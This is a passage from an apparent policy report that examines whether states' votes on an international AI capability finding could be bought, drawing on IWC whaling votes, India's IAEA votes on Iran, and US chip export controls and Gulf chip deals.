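The International Whaling Commission has more in common with a body that judges AI. Its members vote on partly scientific questions, such as catch quotas, ocean sanctuaries and permits for research whaling. Any country can join for a modest fee, and each member has one vote and none has a veto. Most members have no whaling industry, just as most states have no company that trains leading AI models.

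Dippel studied the International Whaling Commission because its donors never changed sides. Japan led the pro-whaling camp, while the United States, Britain and France opposed it. In voting records from 1991 to 2006, Britain voted with Japan on only four of 163 proposals and the United States on two. But many poorer members did change sides, mostly to join Japan.

He counted a country as pro-whaling in any year when it voted with Japan on more than three quarters of proposals. He then compared how its Japanese aid and its American, British and French aid changed after it became pro-whaling. This is a stricter test than looking at Japanese aid alone, because a country that was becoming more prominent or better governed would probably attract more aid from all four donors. A rise in Japanese aid relative to the others would be harder to explain that way.

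Japanese aid rose only after countries joined the pro-whaling camp. It was about $9 per person higher after one year and about $18 higher after two, and it stayed at that level. Aid from the three opponents fell by a similar amount, but it had started falling three or four years earlier. Once Dippel allowed for that trend, he could no longer show that joining Japan had caused the cuts. Countries that were already losing Western aid may have been more willing to join Japan, or Japan may have sought them out.

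Much of the result comes from Caribbean islands such as Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica and Grenada, and the amounts were tiny. For an island of 70,000 people, $18 per person is about $1.3 million a year.

Two earlier studies, by Miller and Dolšak and by Strand and Truman, had also linked Japanese aid to whaling votes. Dippel criticizes both for looking only at Japan's aid and only at existing members. When he reran their analyses with standard corrections, the results disappeared. His own study also has a weakness. Because countries chose when to join Japan, something else might have pushed Japanese aid up and Western aid down at the same moment. His timing evidence makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

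By 2005 the pro-whaling camp included 25 aid recipients, about 65 percent of the aid recipients in the International Whaling Commission, and landlocked Mongolia had joined it. In 2006 Japan's side won its first resolution, which criticized the debate as unscientific. But Japan never came close to the large majority it needed to end the ban on commercial whaling. A capability council that decided by simple majority would be much easier to capture with the same effort, so the voting rule may matter more than the size of the payments.

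Most countries that moved toward Japan were new members, and few had switched sides. In a conference where every party has one vote, paying a state to join may be easier than persuading a member to change its position, because a new member has no past votes to explain.

### India's votes on Iran

The closest precedent for a vote on AI capability took place at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The inspectors report what they find, but the agency's Board of Governors, 35 states with one vote each, decides whether it amounts to "non-compliance". The Board can then report the country to the Security Council.

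In July 2005, the United States agreed to share civilian nuclear technology and fuel with India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had faced American sanctions after its 1998 nuclear tests. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military programs and open the civilian one to inspection. The deal needed approval from Congress and an exception from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules.

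Until then, New Delhi had resisted American requests to refer Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association. It wanted a gas pipeline from Iran and preferred discussion to confrontation. On 24 September 2005, the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. India voted in favor, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005). Venezuela cast the only vote against, and China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa and Pakistan were among those that abstained.

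In the Indian Embassy's *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution on the Iran Nuclear Issue* (2005), the delegation said that finding Iran non-compliant "is not justified" and that it would be inaccurate to call the situation a threat to international peace. India still voted for the resolution, explaining that the text addressed its two main concerns.

The next vote, on whether to report Iran to the Security Council, came in February 2006. A week before the meeting, the American ambassador, David Mulford, told the Press Trust of India that if India did not vote in favor, the effect on members of Congress would be "devastating" and the nuclear initiative would "die in the Congress". He added that the Nuclear Suppliers Group might ask why it should make an exception for India. After an uproar, he released a transcript and said that journalists had taken his remarks out of context. In the transcript,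 which appears in Outlook India's *The Mulford Madness*, he gives the warning but also says repeatedly that India would vote according to its own national interest.

India's foreign ministry rejected any link between the vote and the deal, CBS News reported in *Ambassador Warns India On Nuke Deal*. But Bhaskar's *Belling the nuclear cat* called the warning factually true and noted that Senator John Kerry had said much the same in New Delhi on 12 January. On 4 February the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran, and India again voted in favor.

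A year later, Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, told an audience in New Delhi that both votes had been "coerced", according to *India's anti-Iran votes were coerced, says former U.S. official* (Varadarajan, 2007). *Rademaker is not a U.S. official* (Varadarajan, 2007) recounts Mulford's reply that Rademaker was no longer an American official and that the report was inaccurate, as well as the rebuttal published by the newspaper, The Hindu. Rademaker had recently joined a lobbying firm that India had hired to promote the nuclear deal. He had little to gain from embarrassing his firm's client, though a former official may also tend to overrate what American pressure achieved.

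### Did the deal change India's votes?

*Nuclear Iran* (Kumaraswamy, 2007) describes a widespread belief that India's votes largely reflected its new friendship with Washington and its hopes for closer ties. The left-wing parties that supported India's government accused it of selling out an old ally. The sequence of events also suggests that relations with Washington influenced the votes, and so does the delegation's explanation, because governments rarely call a finding unjustified while voting for it.

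But India also had reasons of its own. Mulford said Indian officials had told him that their neighborhood had enough nuclear weapons already. *Vote at IAEA Not Anti-Iranian But Pro-India*, a commentary from the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, argues that India helped shape the September text so that the Board did not refer Iran immediately, which gave all sides more time. It argues that after winning that compromise, India could not abstain without losing credibility.

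A later vote supports this reading. In November 2009 the Board passed another resolution on Iran by 25 votes to 3, with six abstentions, and India voted in favor, according to the Indian government's answer in the Lok Sabha's *Vote in Favour of IAEA* (2009). By then Congress had approved the nuclear deal and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had granted the exception, so Washington could no longer withhold either. India still valued American goodwill, so the 2009 vote is evidence against a simple purchase, but it isn't conclusive.

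The most plausible account is that the deal moved India from abstaining to voting "yes". Twelve states abstained in September 2005, including several large developing countries that India usually sided with, and nothing suggests that India was ever likely to vote against the resolution. India therefore lost little by changing its vote, while the benefit at stake was very large and hard to find elsewhere. In the earlier formula, *S* was high, *u* was low, and Mulford's warning made *q* obvious.

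India's vote was also not decisive, since the September resolution would have passed 21 to 1 without it. CBS News reported that European governments already believed in January that they had enough votes, but still wanted support from Russia, China and leading developing countries. Mulford gave a similar reason, saying that India had "arrived on the world stage". This qualifies the claim that a buyer gains little from one more vote when the count is lopsided. A finding that only Western governments supported would look partisan, and a "yes" from a state like India makes it harder to dismiss. A government that wanted a halt to AI training might pay for such votes even after it had a majority.

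### From reactors to chips

Nuclear technology resembles AI chips in that a few governments control its export, and a buyer can't get around them just by offering a higher price. But India had worse alternatives than a state seeking chips today. Nearly all the major nuclear exporters belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the exception Washington was promoting would open most of the market to India at once. No comparable group governs all chip exports, and a state that Washington refuses can at least ask Beijing.

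Congress also made the administration's threat more believable, because Congress would be the one to carry it out. A supplier that profits from a sale has trouble convincing the buyer that it would refuse, and the administration plainly wanted the nuclear deal. Mulford could acknowledge this and still say that the deal would die, not "because the Administration would want it to" but because Congress would stop considering it. The threat was also easier to deny, since he could present it as a prediction.

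In November 2006, the Senate voted 59 to 38 against an amendment that would have made the deal depend on India suspending military cooperation with Iran, according to Voteview's *109th Congress > Senate > Vote 635* (2006). The margin was comfortable, but 38 senators were willing to risk an agreement the administration wanted over India's relations with a third country.

Chip exports work differently because BIS, an executive agency, issues the licenses. An official could still warn that Congress might react to an unpopular approval by tightening the law, but that warning is weaker than telling a buyer that Congress must vote on its deal. The tactic would be stronger if Congress gave itself the power to block individual sales.

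The two kinds of finding also affect voters differently. The resolutions on Iran burdened one country, and India lost mainly some Iranian goodwill and perhaps a pipeline. A capability finding that triggered a halt would affect every country that makes or uses advanced AI, so some voters would have much more to lose than India did. Others would have almost nothing at stake, like the members of the Whaling Commission that have no whalers. Small payments should work on countries with little at stake, but those with much to lose would require something closer to the nuclear deal.

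The IAEA Board recorded each state's vote, so Congress could check how India had voted, which a secret ballot would have prevented. The record also exposed India's government to its critics at home. The government could answer them with a written explanation disputing the finding, and this did not hurt Washington because the vote still counted in full. A state that trades its vote on AI capability for chips could likewise vote "yes" while putting its doubts about the tests on the record.

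India also had to vote first. It did so in September 2005 and February 2006, but the U.S. Congress did not give the nuclear agreement final approval until October 2008.

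## US export controls as something to give or withhold

A chip license, unlike India's nuclear deal, does not need congressional approval. The executive branch decides which buyers need a license, how officials judge applications and what conditions they attach, so it can change its offer to a foreign government within days. But licensing gives Washington leverage only over buyers who need a license, and buyers in most countries do not.

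### What the law lets officials change

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS restrict exports on grounds of national security or foreign policy. The controls cover goods leaving the United States, moving between foreign countries, or being transferred within one. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, they also cover some goods that never enter the United States, including advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. So if TSMC makes an Nvidia chip in Taiwan, BIS can restrict a server company from shipping it to Brazil.

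Foreign policy is a broad ground for export controls and would cover a state's vote on a capability finding, so an official who took the vote into account would probably be acting within the statute. BIS already cites reasons that have little to do with where chips might end up. It justified easier access for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026 partly by their help in a military operation and their investments in the United States (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register).

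BIS can also move fast, because the Act exempts its rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and wait for comments. It released its latest chip rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later.

BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy Departments on individual license applications, and disputes can go to the president. The State Department, which handles votes in international bodies, therefore has a say in licensing. BIS does not always control its own rules. BIS (2026) said the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale took that wording as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing the rule. A foreign government would be wise to get any promise about licenses from the White House.

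Officials can adjust several terms of export controls, including which chips need a license. BIS decides this by measuring chips' performance, and it can change the criteria. In 2023 it stopped counting the speed of the connections between chips and began counting computing power relative to chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. But new criteria apply to buyers in every controlled country, so changing them is a poor way to reward a single vote.

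Officials can aim the other terms at one country or company. They can cap the quantity, as in a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register that limits a supplier's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers in the United States. They can approve some buyers by name and leave out their competitors. They can also delay a decision on an application, as they did with Microsoft's equipment for G42.

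Washington can also put an expiry date on what it gives. In November 2025 BIS suspended for one year a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to affiliates of the listed companies, as part of a truce in which China put off new controls on rare earth minerals. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then added only two months, to 10 January 2027. Washington has therefore already eased an export control in return for another government's concession, although that government was Beijing and the concession concerned minerals, not a vote. A short extension also gives the other side a reason to keep its side of the deal. In a bargain over a capability finding, a chip approval could lapse a month after the council was due to vote.

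### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration came closest to giving Washington leverage over almost every buyer at once. In January 2025, during the administration's last week in office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule). It extended the license requirement from about 40 countries to the whole world, with exemptions for the closest allies. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

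| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
| Middle | Well over 100 others, including India, Brazil, Poland, Switzerland, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Singapore | Capped |
| Third | Arms-embargoed states, including China and Russia, and Macau | Almost none |

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000. Each middle-tier country could receive 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap and would refuse applications after that. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count toward the cap.

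Data-center operators that met American security standards could get their own allowances. A company from a middle-tier country could qualify for up to 320,000 chips over two years. Microsoft and other companies from first-tier countries could each place up to 7 percent of their worldwide AI capacity in any single middle-tier country. The cap therefore restricted local firms without approval the most.

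A government could also double its country's cap, to about 100,000 H100s, by signing an agreement to align its export controls, energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. The additional 50,000 chips would have cost about $1.6 billion at 2025 prices. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, BIS described the purpose as giving access to destinations "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations".

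On paper, any government could earn the larger cap in the same way, regardless of how it voted. In practice, American officials would have decided country by country whether each government had aligned itself closely enough. More than a hundred governments would have had a reason to open talks with Washington about chips, and those talks could have extended to other subjects.

Critics expected middle-tier governments either to bargain or to turn to China. The cap and the way around it were both public, so a state with money or strategic weight could hold out for better terms than the standard doubling. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, made the argument about China in February 2025. He noted that the middle tier included American friends such as Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel, and warned that countries in their position would look elsewhere, meaning China, for AI infrastructure.

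The warning was about the future, because in 2025 Chinese companies had few advanced chips to spare. But a government planning a data center for the next decade might reasonably prefer a supplier whose government had not placed it in the second tier. Washington would have lost some leverage over countries that won exceptions, because it had less left to promise them, and over countries that built their data centers around Huawei, because it had less to threaten them with.

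On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that industry and American partners and allies protested the rule at the time. BIS said the rule damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. With the announcement, Washington gave second-tier countries most of what the rule would have let it bargain over, and got nothing in return.

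For the next 18 months the worldwide requirement stayed in the regulations, but BIS applied it only to certain country groups and to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed states or Macau. After exporters asked about the headquarters rule, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country still needed a license. During those 18 months BIS could probably have brought back worldwide licensing by announcing that it would enforce the requirement everywhere.

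### The draft rule of March 2026

The administration considered bringing it back. On 26 February 2026, a draft rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" appeared on the list of measures awaiting White House review. It would have required American approval for nearly all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026).

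US officials considered setting stricter conditions for larger orders of AI chips, according to the Reuters report in EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give assurances to Washington. For 200,000 chips or more, officials considered asking the buyer's country to invest in data centers in the United States or give security guarantees.

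Buying 200,000 chips would cost about $5.7 billion at the estimated price of those for G42 and Humain, so few countries would ever have faced the investment condition. The assurances would have affected more potential swing voters, because they would have involved a foreign ministry in purchases that companies can otherwise make on their own.

The investment condition is still the more revealing of the two, because a data center in Texas does nothing to stop a chip in Riyadh from reaching China. Officials were considering whether to make export approval depend on a benefit unrelated to the risk of the export, and a vote would be another such benefit. But investment is easier to defend at home, since an administration can publicize it, while it would have to deny trading export approval for a vote.

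The Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule on 13 March. An official said it had only ever been a draft and all discussions of it were preliminary (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). A former official attributed the withdrawal to differing views within the administration about how to pursue AI dominance while protecting national security. Three days later, another part of the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales of American AI abroad. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai regard the program as a separate, parallel policy, not a new version of the draft.

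### Which countries need a license in late 2026

BIS's rule of 16 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deleted the worldwide requirement, so which buyers must apply depends once again on the country lists.

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Three matter for chips: D:1, for national security concerns; D:4, for missile technology; and D:5, for states under an American arms embargo. A country in one of these groups is exempt from the chip requirement if it is also a trusted partner in group A:5 or A:6. The United Arab Emirates, which joined A:5 in July, is an exception and still faces a looser version of the requirement. The November rule added five countries that BIS considers likely routes for diverting chips to China.

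| Buyer's location | License for advanced chips | How BIS judges applications |
|---|---|---|
| D:5 states, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Macau | Required | Presumes refusal, but reviews some weaker chips for China and Macau case by case |
| Other states in D:1 and D:4 | Required | Presumes approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Required, except for approved buyers | Presumes approval |
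| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Required, except for American-owned companies | Case by case |
| All other countries | Not required in most cases | |

The review policies for the first three rows come from A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The phrase "in most cases" allows for two exceptions. A company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 state or Macau needs a license wherever it operates, and a data center that serves such companies may need one wherever it is located.

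The license requirement now covers about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). In 2023, BIS extended it beyond China and Macau to countries including Egypt, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Oman and Bahrain, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Kazakhstan and its Central Asian neighbors were in group D:1 at the time. That leaves nearly 150 of the UN's 193 members, including India, Mexico, Nigeria, Kenya, Chile and the Philippines, whose companies can generally buy advanced American chips without a US license.

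Washington cannot use the license to win votes from those states. A Kenyan company can already buy the chips, so a promise to allow the sale is worth nothing and *q* is zero in the earlier formula. Washington could still offer money or help with financing, but that would come out of its own budget.

Licenses give Washington little leverage over the D:1 and D:4 states too. Because there is a published presumption of approval, their governments expect to get chips regardless of how they vote, and Washington would have to explain a refusal. Officials could still delay an application or reduce the quantity. An approval would be a real concession to a D:5 state, but it would be conspicuous, and many of these states are adversaries that Washington would not trust with the chips.

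Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are the most exposed to US licensing decisions. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS considers each application on its merits, weighing national security, American foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement. An official could therefore approve or refuse most of these applications without departing from stated policy.

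Of the 45 or so countries, 22 are in group D:5, which leaves about 23 where approval is realistic but not automatic. If the ten elected council seats in the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It went to states at random, these 23 countries would win only about one of them. The number would probably be higher in practice, because regions tend to elect their larger members, and the 23 include Brazil, Indonesia, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Even so, licenses alone would rarely influence enough members to decide a vote.

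### New ways to extend the lever

Under the November rule, the Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the list without another full rule, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Possible consequences include import restrictions, new license requirements, a lower status in the export control system and blacklisting of the companies involved.

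These threats need a pretext. The stated ground for designation is the risk that chips will leak to restricted buyers, and officials could easily make that case against a busy shipping hub. It would be harder to make against a country that has bought a few hundred chips, and a designation a week after a vote against US wishes would look like retaliation.

BIS can also write to individual companies and tell them they need a license for particular goods because of the risk that the goods will end up in a restricted data center. Such a letter could hold up a single shipment to almost any country without a public announcement. That would be useful to someone trying to influence a vote, because only the supplier, the buyer and perhaps the buyer's government would know.

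The administration has given up the Diffusion Rule's claim over nearly every buyer of chips but kept the power to single out a few. This helps with buying votes in some ways, because Washington can put pressure on the one state it needs without annoying a hundred others. But under the Diffusion Rule a government could have gained something by negotiating with Washington, while a government that fears designation can only hope to keep what it has.

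### Chinese customers in foreign data centers

The main purpose of the November rule was to close a gap. Chinese companies could not import the best American chips, but they could rent time on the same chips in Malaysia or elsewhere. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service and did not fall under export controls.

An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in, or owned from, a D:5 state or Macau. That equals about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026, citing TechCrunch). WilmerHale points out that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a license as a small order.

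Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked data centers or by selling through an intermediary. If an operator will not say who its customers are, the exporter must assume that the operator exceeds the limit. The requirement still applies after the chips are delivered, so a data center that takes on a large Chinese customer next year will need a license then. Operators that already had such customers must get a license by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future chips. BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

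The rule gives Washington some influence in countries where it otherwise requires no license. A data center in one of those countries needs no BIS license until it rents a few racks of servers to a Chinese company, after which it depends on a case-by-case decision. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not said which factors it will consider, or what happens to operators that apply and get no answer in time. This uncertainty makes it easier for unstated considerations to affect the decision, and for governments to suspect that they have.

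The rule also limits what Beijing can offer. In exchange for a vote, China could supply chips, or it could have a Chinese technology company sign a long lease on a data center that a swing state wanted to build. If the data center uses American chips and the lease is sizeable, the lease now needs an American license. To avoid that requirement, Beijing would have to supply Chinese chips as well as the customer, and Chinese chips are scarcer.

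Designing AI chips at home does not reliably free a state from dependence on Washington. Chip factories anywhere need a license to ship advanced chips for a designer that BIS has not approved or authorized, and companies with headquarters outside a set of favored countries cannot become authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israel as a country whose designers will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

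The legal basis for all this is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Congress has not passed the bill. If a court decided that BIS cannot regulate the renting of computing power, the US would lose its leverage over chips already abroad. It could still withhold future shipments, which matter more to an operator that wants to stay competitive.

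### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

The first reactions show what a new license requirement can get from a government. On the day of the rule's release, Singapore's spokesperson said the country does not condone companies using their association with it to break other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The next day Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials carry out checks in Singapore, and a minister met the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler. They agreed to work out arrangements for continued access, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there should comply.

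The speed is striking, but both governments were offering something close to what BIS had asked for. Cooperation on enforcement is one of BIS's published criteria, and it protects Singapore's reputation. Singapore had also allowed such a check as recently as June 2025. A vote on a capability finding would be a larger favor and harder to explain at home.

Singapore and Malaysia also have less at stake than the headlines suggested. Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its chip revenue to Singapore, but only about 1 percent of the chips stay there, according to 2025 figures. Wong said that Singapore could manage a fall in the trade passing through and that he worried more about chips for local companies. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, but American-owned companies there can keep importing chips without a license if their suppliers report the sales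 each month. Washington can therefore use the license requirement to put pressure on Malaysian and other foreign operators, but not on American-owned data centers unless it first removes the exemption, which American companies would be the first to oppose.

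## Chip and data-center deals with the Gulf states

Unlike Singapore and Malaysia, which were defending access to chips they already had, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have had to bargain for theirs since 2023, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to the Gulf for fear that they would end up in China. The Gulf deals are the fullest record of what Washington asks for in return for chips, so they are the best place to check whether it asks for international votes.

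### The May 2025 framework

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, two days after his administration gave up the Diffusion Rule. He and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled plans for a ten-square-mile campus of AI data centers with an eventual capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 would build it and American companies would help run it. Only American cloud companies and other approved providers would get the computing power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The National (2025) quoted an estimate by Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, that the finished campus could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips.

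The two governments also agreed on a framework for chip exports. Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 (Hawkins, 2025, *US approves some Nvidia chip sales to UAE*). The other 400,000 would go to American companies with data centers in the Emirates, such as Microsoft and Oracle (Chavez, 2025, *U.S. AI Statecraft*). At that rate, filling the campus would take five years.

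In return, the Emirates would invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar's worth of chips it received. It had separately promised to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year, without specifying projects. The matching commitment is much smaller. At the earlier estimate of $1 billion for 35,000 chips, 500,000 chips would cost about $14 billion, so full matching would mean about $14 billion of investment a year. But it is easier to enforce, because officials can check whether the $14 billion has appeared and hold back the next licenses if it hasn't. Without a list of projects, nobody can tell in the third year whether the ten-year pledge is on schedule.

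The framework divided the Trump administration. Before the trip, officials had at one point planned to approve only about 100,000 chips a year, and some felt that the United States got too little in return for raising the number to 500,000, especially on China. Some also thought the security conditions lacked detail. Hawkins does not report any of them complaining that the United States missed a chance to win Emirati support in international bodies.

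Huawei was courting Emirati customers at the time, but it offered only a few thousand older chips, along with remote access to better systems in China. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, saw the competition as a reason to move quickly. Other officials thought the small offer showed how little Huawei could supply. If they were right, the Emirates had no good alternative to an American deal, the surplus *S* from that deal was very large, and Washington could have asked for more than it did.

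### The first licenses

BIS issued the first licenses under the framework about five months later. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies and none for G42. An American official told Hawkins that the approval came after the Emirates had made concrete plans to invest an equal amount, and that the timing of further licenses would depend partly on how those plans developed. Some Emirati officials were frustrated by the pace.

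Exchanging in batches protected both governments, because if either stopped delivering, the other would lose only one batch. A government could not buy a vote in exactly this way, because a council member casts a single vote and cannot deliver it in batches.

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales directly to Gulf companies, with up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), released that day by the Emirati ambassador, lists his country's investments in US data centers, energy systems, chip factories, advanced manufacturing and critical minerals.

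Humain had been waiting for approval since May, when it announced a purchase of 18,000 Nvidia chips. Chavez could find no public record of a license for them by October. The approval came during the first trip to Washington since 2018 by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs Humain. He raised the Saudi investment pledge to $1 trillion on the same visit. American companies also gained customers and sites. According to the Observer, Humain is planning a 500-megawatt data center for Elon Musk's xAI, which would be xAI's first outside the United States.

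### Distance from Huawei

The talks before the November approvals were partly about China, and the wider agreements contain terms to keep technology from foreign adversaries, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. Humain publicly pledged not to buy Huawei equipment. G42 had already promised to cut its ties with Huawei, which allowed Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

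Microsoft and G42 signed a binding security agreement with input from the U.S. and UAE governments, but they have not released its text. Chavez describes G42's removal of Huawei equipment and sale of its stakes in Chinese technology companies as voluntary decisions that went beyond the agreement, though influenced by geopolitics. Hawkins writes that the partnership rested largely on G42's promise to drop Huawei. Both accounts can be true if G42 understood what Washington wanted and did it without a clause requiring it. A government could deliver a vote in the same way, leaving no hidden terms to find.

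The concession was also limited because companies made it, not countries. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, and two Emirati state funds still invest in China, according to EnterpriseAM. By contrast, only a government can cast a vote, though companies and governments in the Gulf are closely linked. The Saudi crown prince runs one of the two buyers, and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs the other.

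### The July 2026 rule for the Emirates

On 10 July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the United Arab Emirates a standing in the export rules that no other Gulf state has. It removed the country from the groups for missile technology and for chemical and biological weapons, and added it to group A:5, alongside NATO members and other allies. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* that the Emirates is the only member of A:5 outside the multilateral regimes through which states coordinate their export controls.

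BIS gave several reasons in the Federal Register. The United States and the Emirates had worked for decades against Iran and the armed groups it supports. Washington had named the Emirates a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and the country had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" during the campaign. It was also America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, and BIS valued its investment at over $1 trillion, a figure that probably includes pledges. BIS also praised Emirati export controls and noted that it keeps its own enforcement officer in the country.

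Only the last reason concerns the risk that chips will reach China. The Bureau of Industry and Security was even more direct in its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), which describes the new status as "in recognition of" the defense partnership and Emirati support for American interests, including the campaign. The Emirates also reaffirmed its promise of matching investment.

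The rule keeps the license requirement for advanced chips but exempts a list of buyers:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

BIS also intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund for AI. Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS bases the decision on American national security and foreign policy interests.

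### The April 2027 deadline

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply through the same process as everyone else to keep their status.

BIS did not define "American company". June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming one could mean moving the headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing the shareholders. She thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to keep its present status than to restructure to qualify. Emirati officials, however, have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company mostly owned by American investors.

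This arrangement is useful to someone seeking a favor from Abu Dhabi because it combines a fixed date, a condition that officials can interpret as they like, and a decision that involves the State Department. If a capability council were due to vote in March 2027, American officials would already have a reason to discuss G42's future with the Emirati government that month. No such vote exists, and nothing suggests that BIS chose the date with diplomacy in mind. The leverage would also be weaker than it looks, because the Emirati government's own agencies keep their access whatever happens to G42.

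### Was the upgrade a reward?

*The Wall Street Journal* reported the change as a reward for helping in the war, in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Emirati forces had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. After the war began, Emirati officials went directly to the White House to ask for a better designation, citing India, which received better trade treatment after it became a Major Defense Partner in 2016. An American official told the newspaper that the Emirates had shown itself to be a reliable ally by choosing to fight.

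BIS's wording supports this account, but the chips probably did not cause the Emirates to fight. Emirati officials had first lobbied Washington against starting the war, and they changed course after Iran's retaliation hit their country hardest. They appear to have fought for their own reasons and then asked for something in return. They had wanted these chips since the Biden administration, and the May 2025 framework had already promised many of them. Military support turned a slow series of licenses into a standing exemption, which the newspaper's sources thought could be worth billions of dollars.

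Siding with Washington also exposed Gulf states to attack. In March attackers struck two Amazon facilities in the Emirates, and Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit an Amazon data center in Bahrain because it supplied intelligence to the American military. A Gulf state that hosts American computing power now has to weigh that danger against the benefits of the deal.

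The exemption left Washington with less to bargain over. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the administration would no longer have room to debate licenses for companies like G42. BIS expects about 50 fewer license applications a year. To pressure an exempt buyer, officials would now have to take away something it already has, which is more visible than delaying a license. Saudi Arabia remains easier to pressure because it did not join group A:5 and Humain holds a license that BIS can revoke. Park suggests that closer defense ties and a better documented record of enforcement help explain why the Emirates did better.

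### The World Liberty investment

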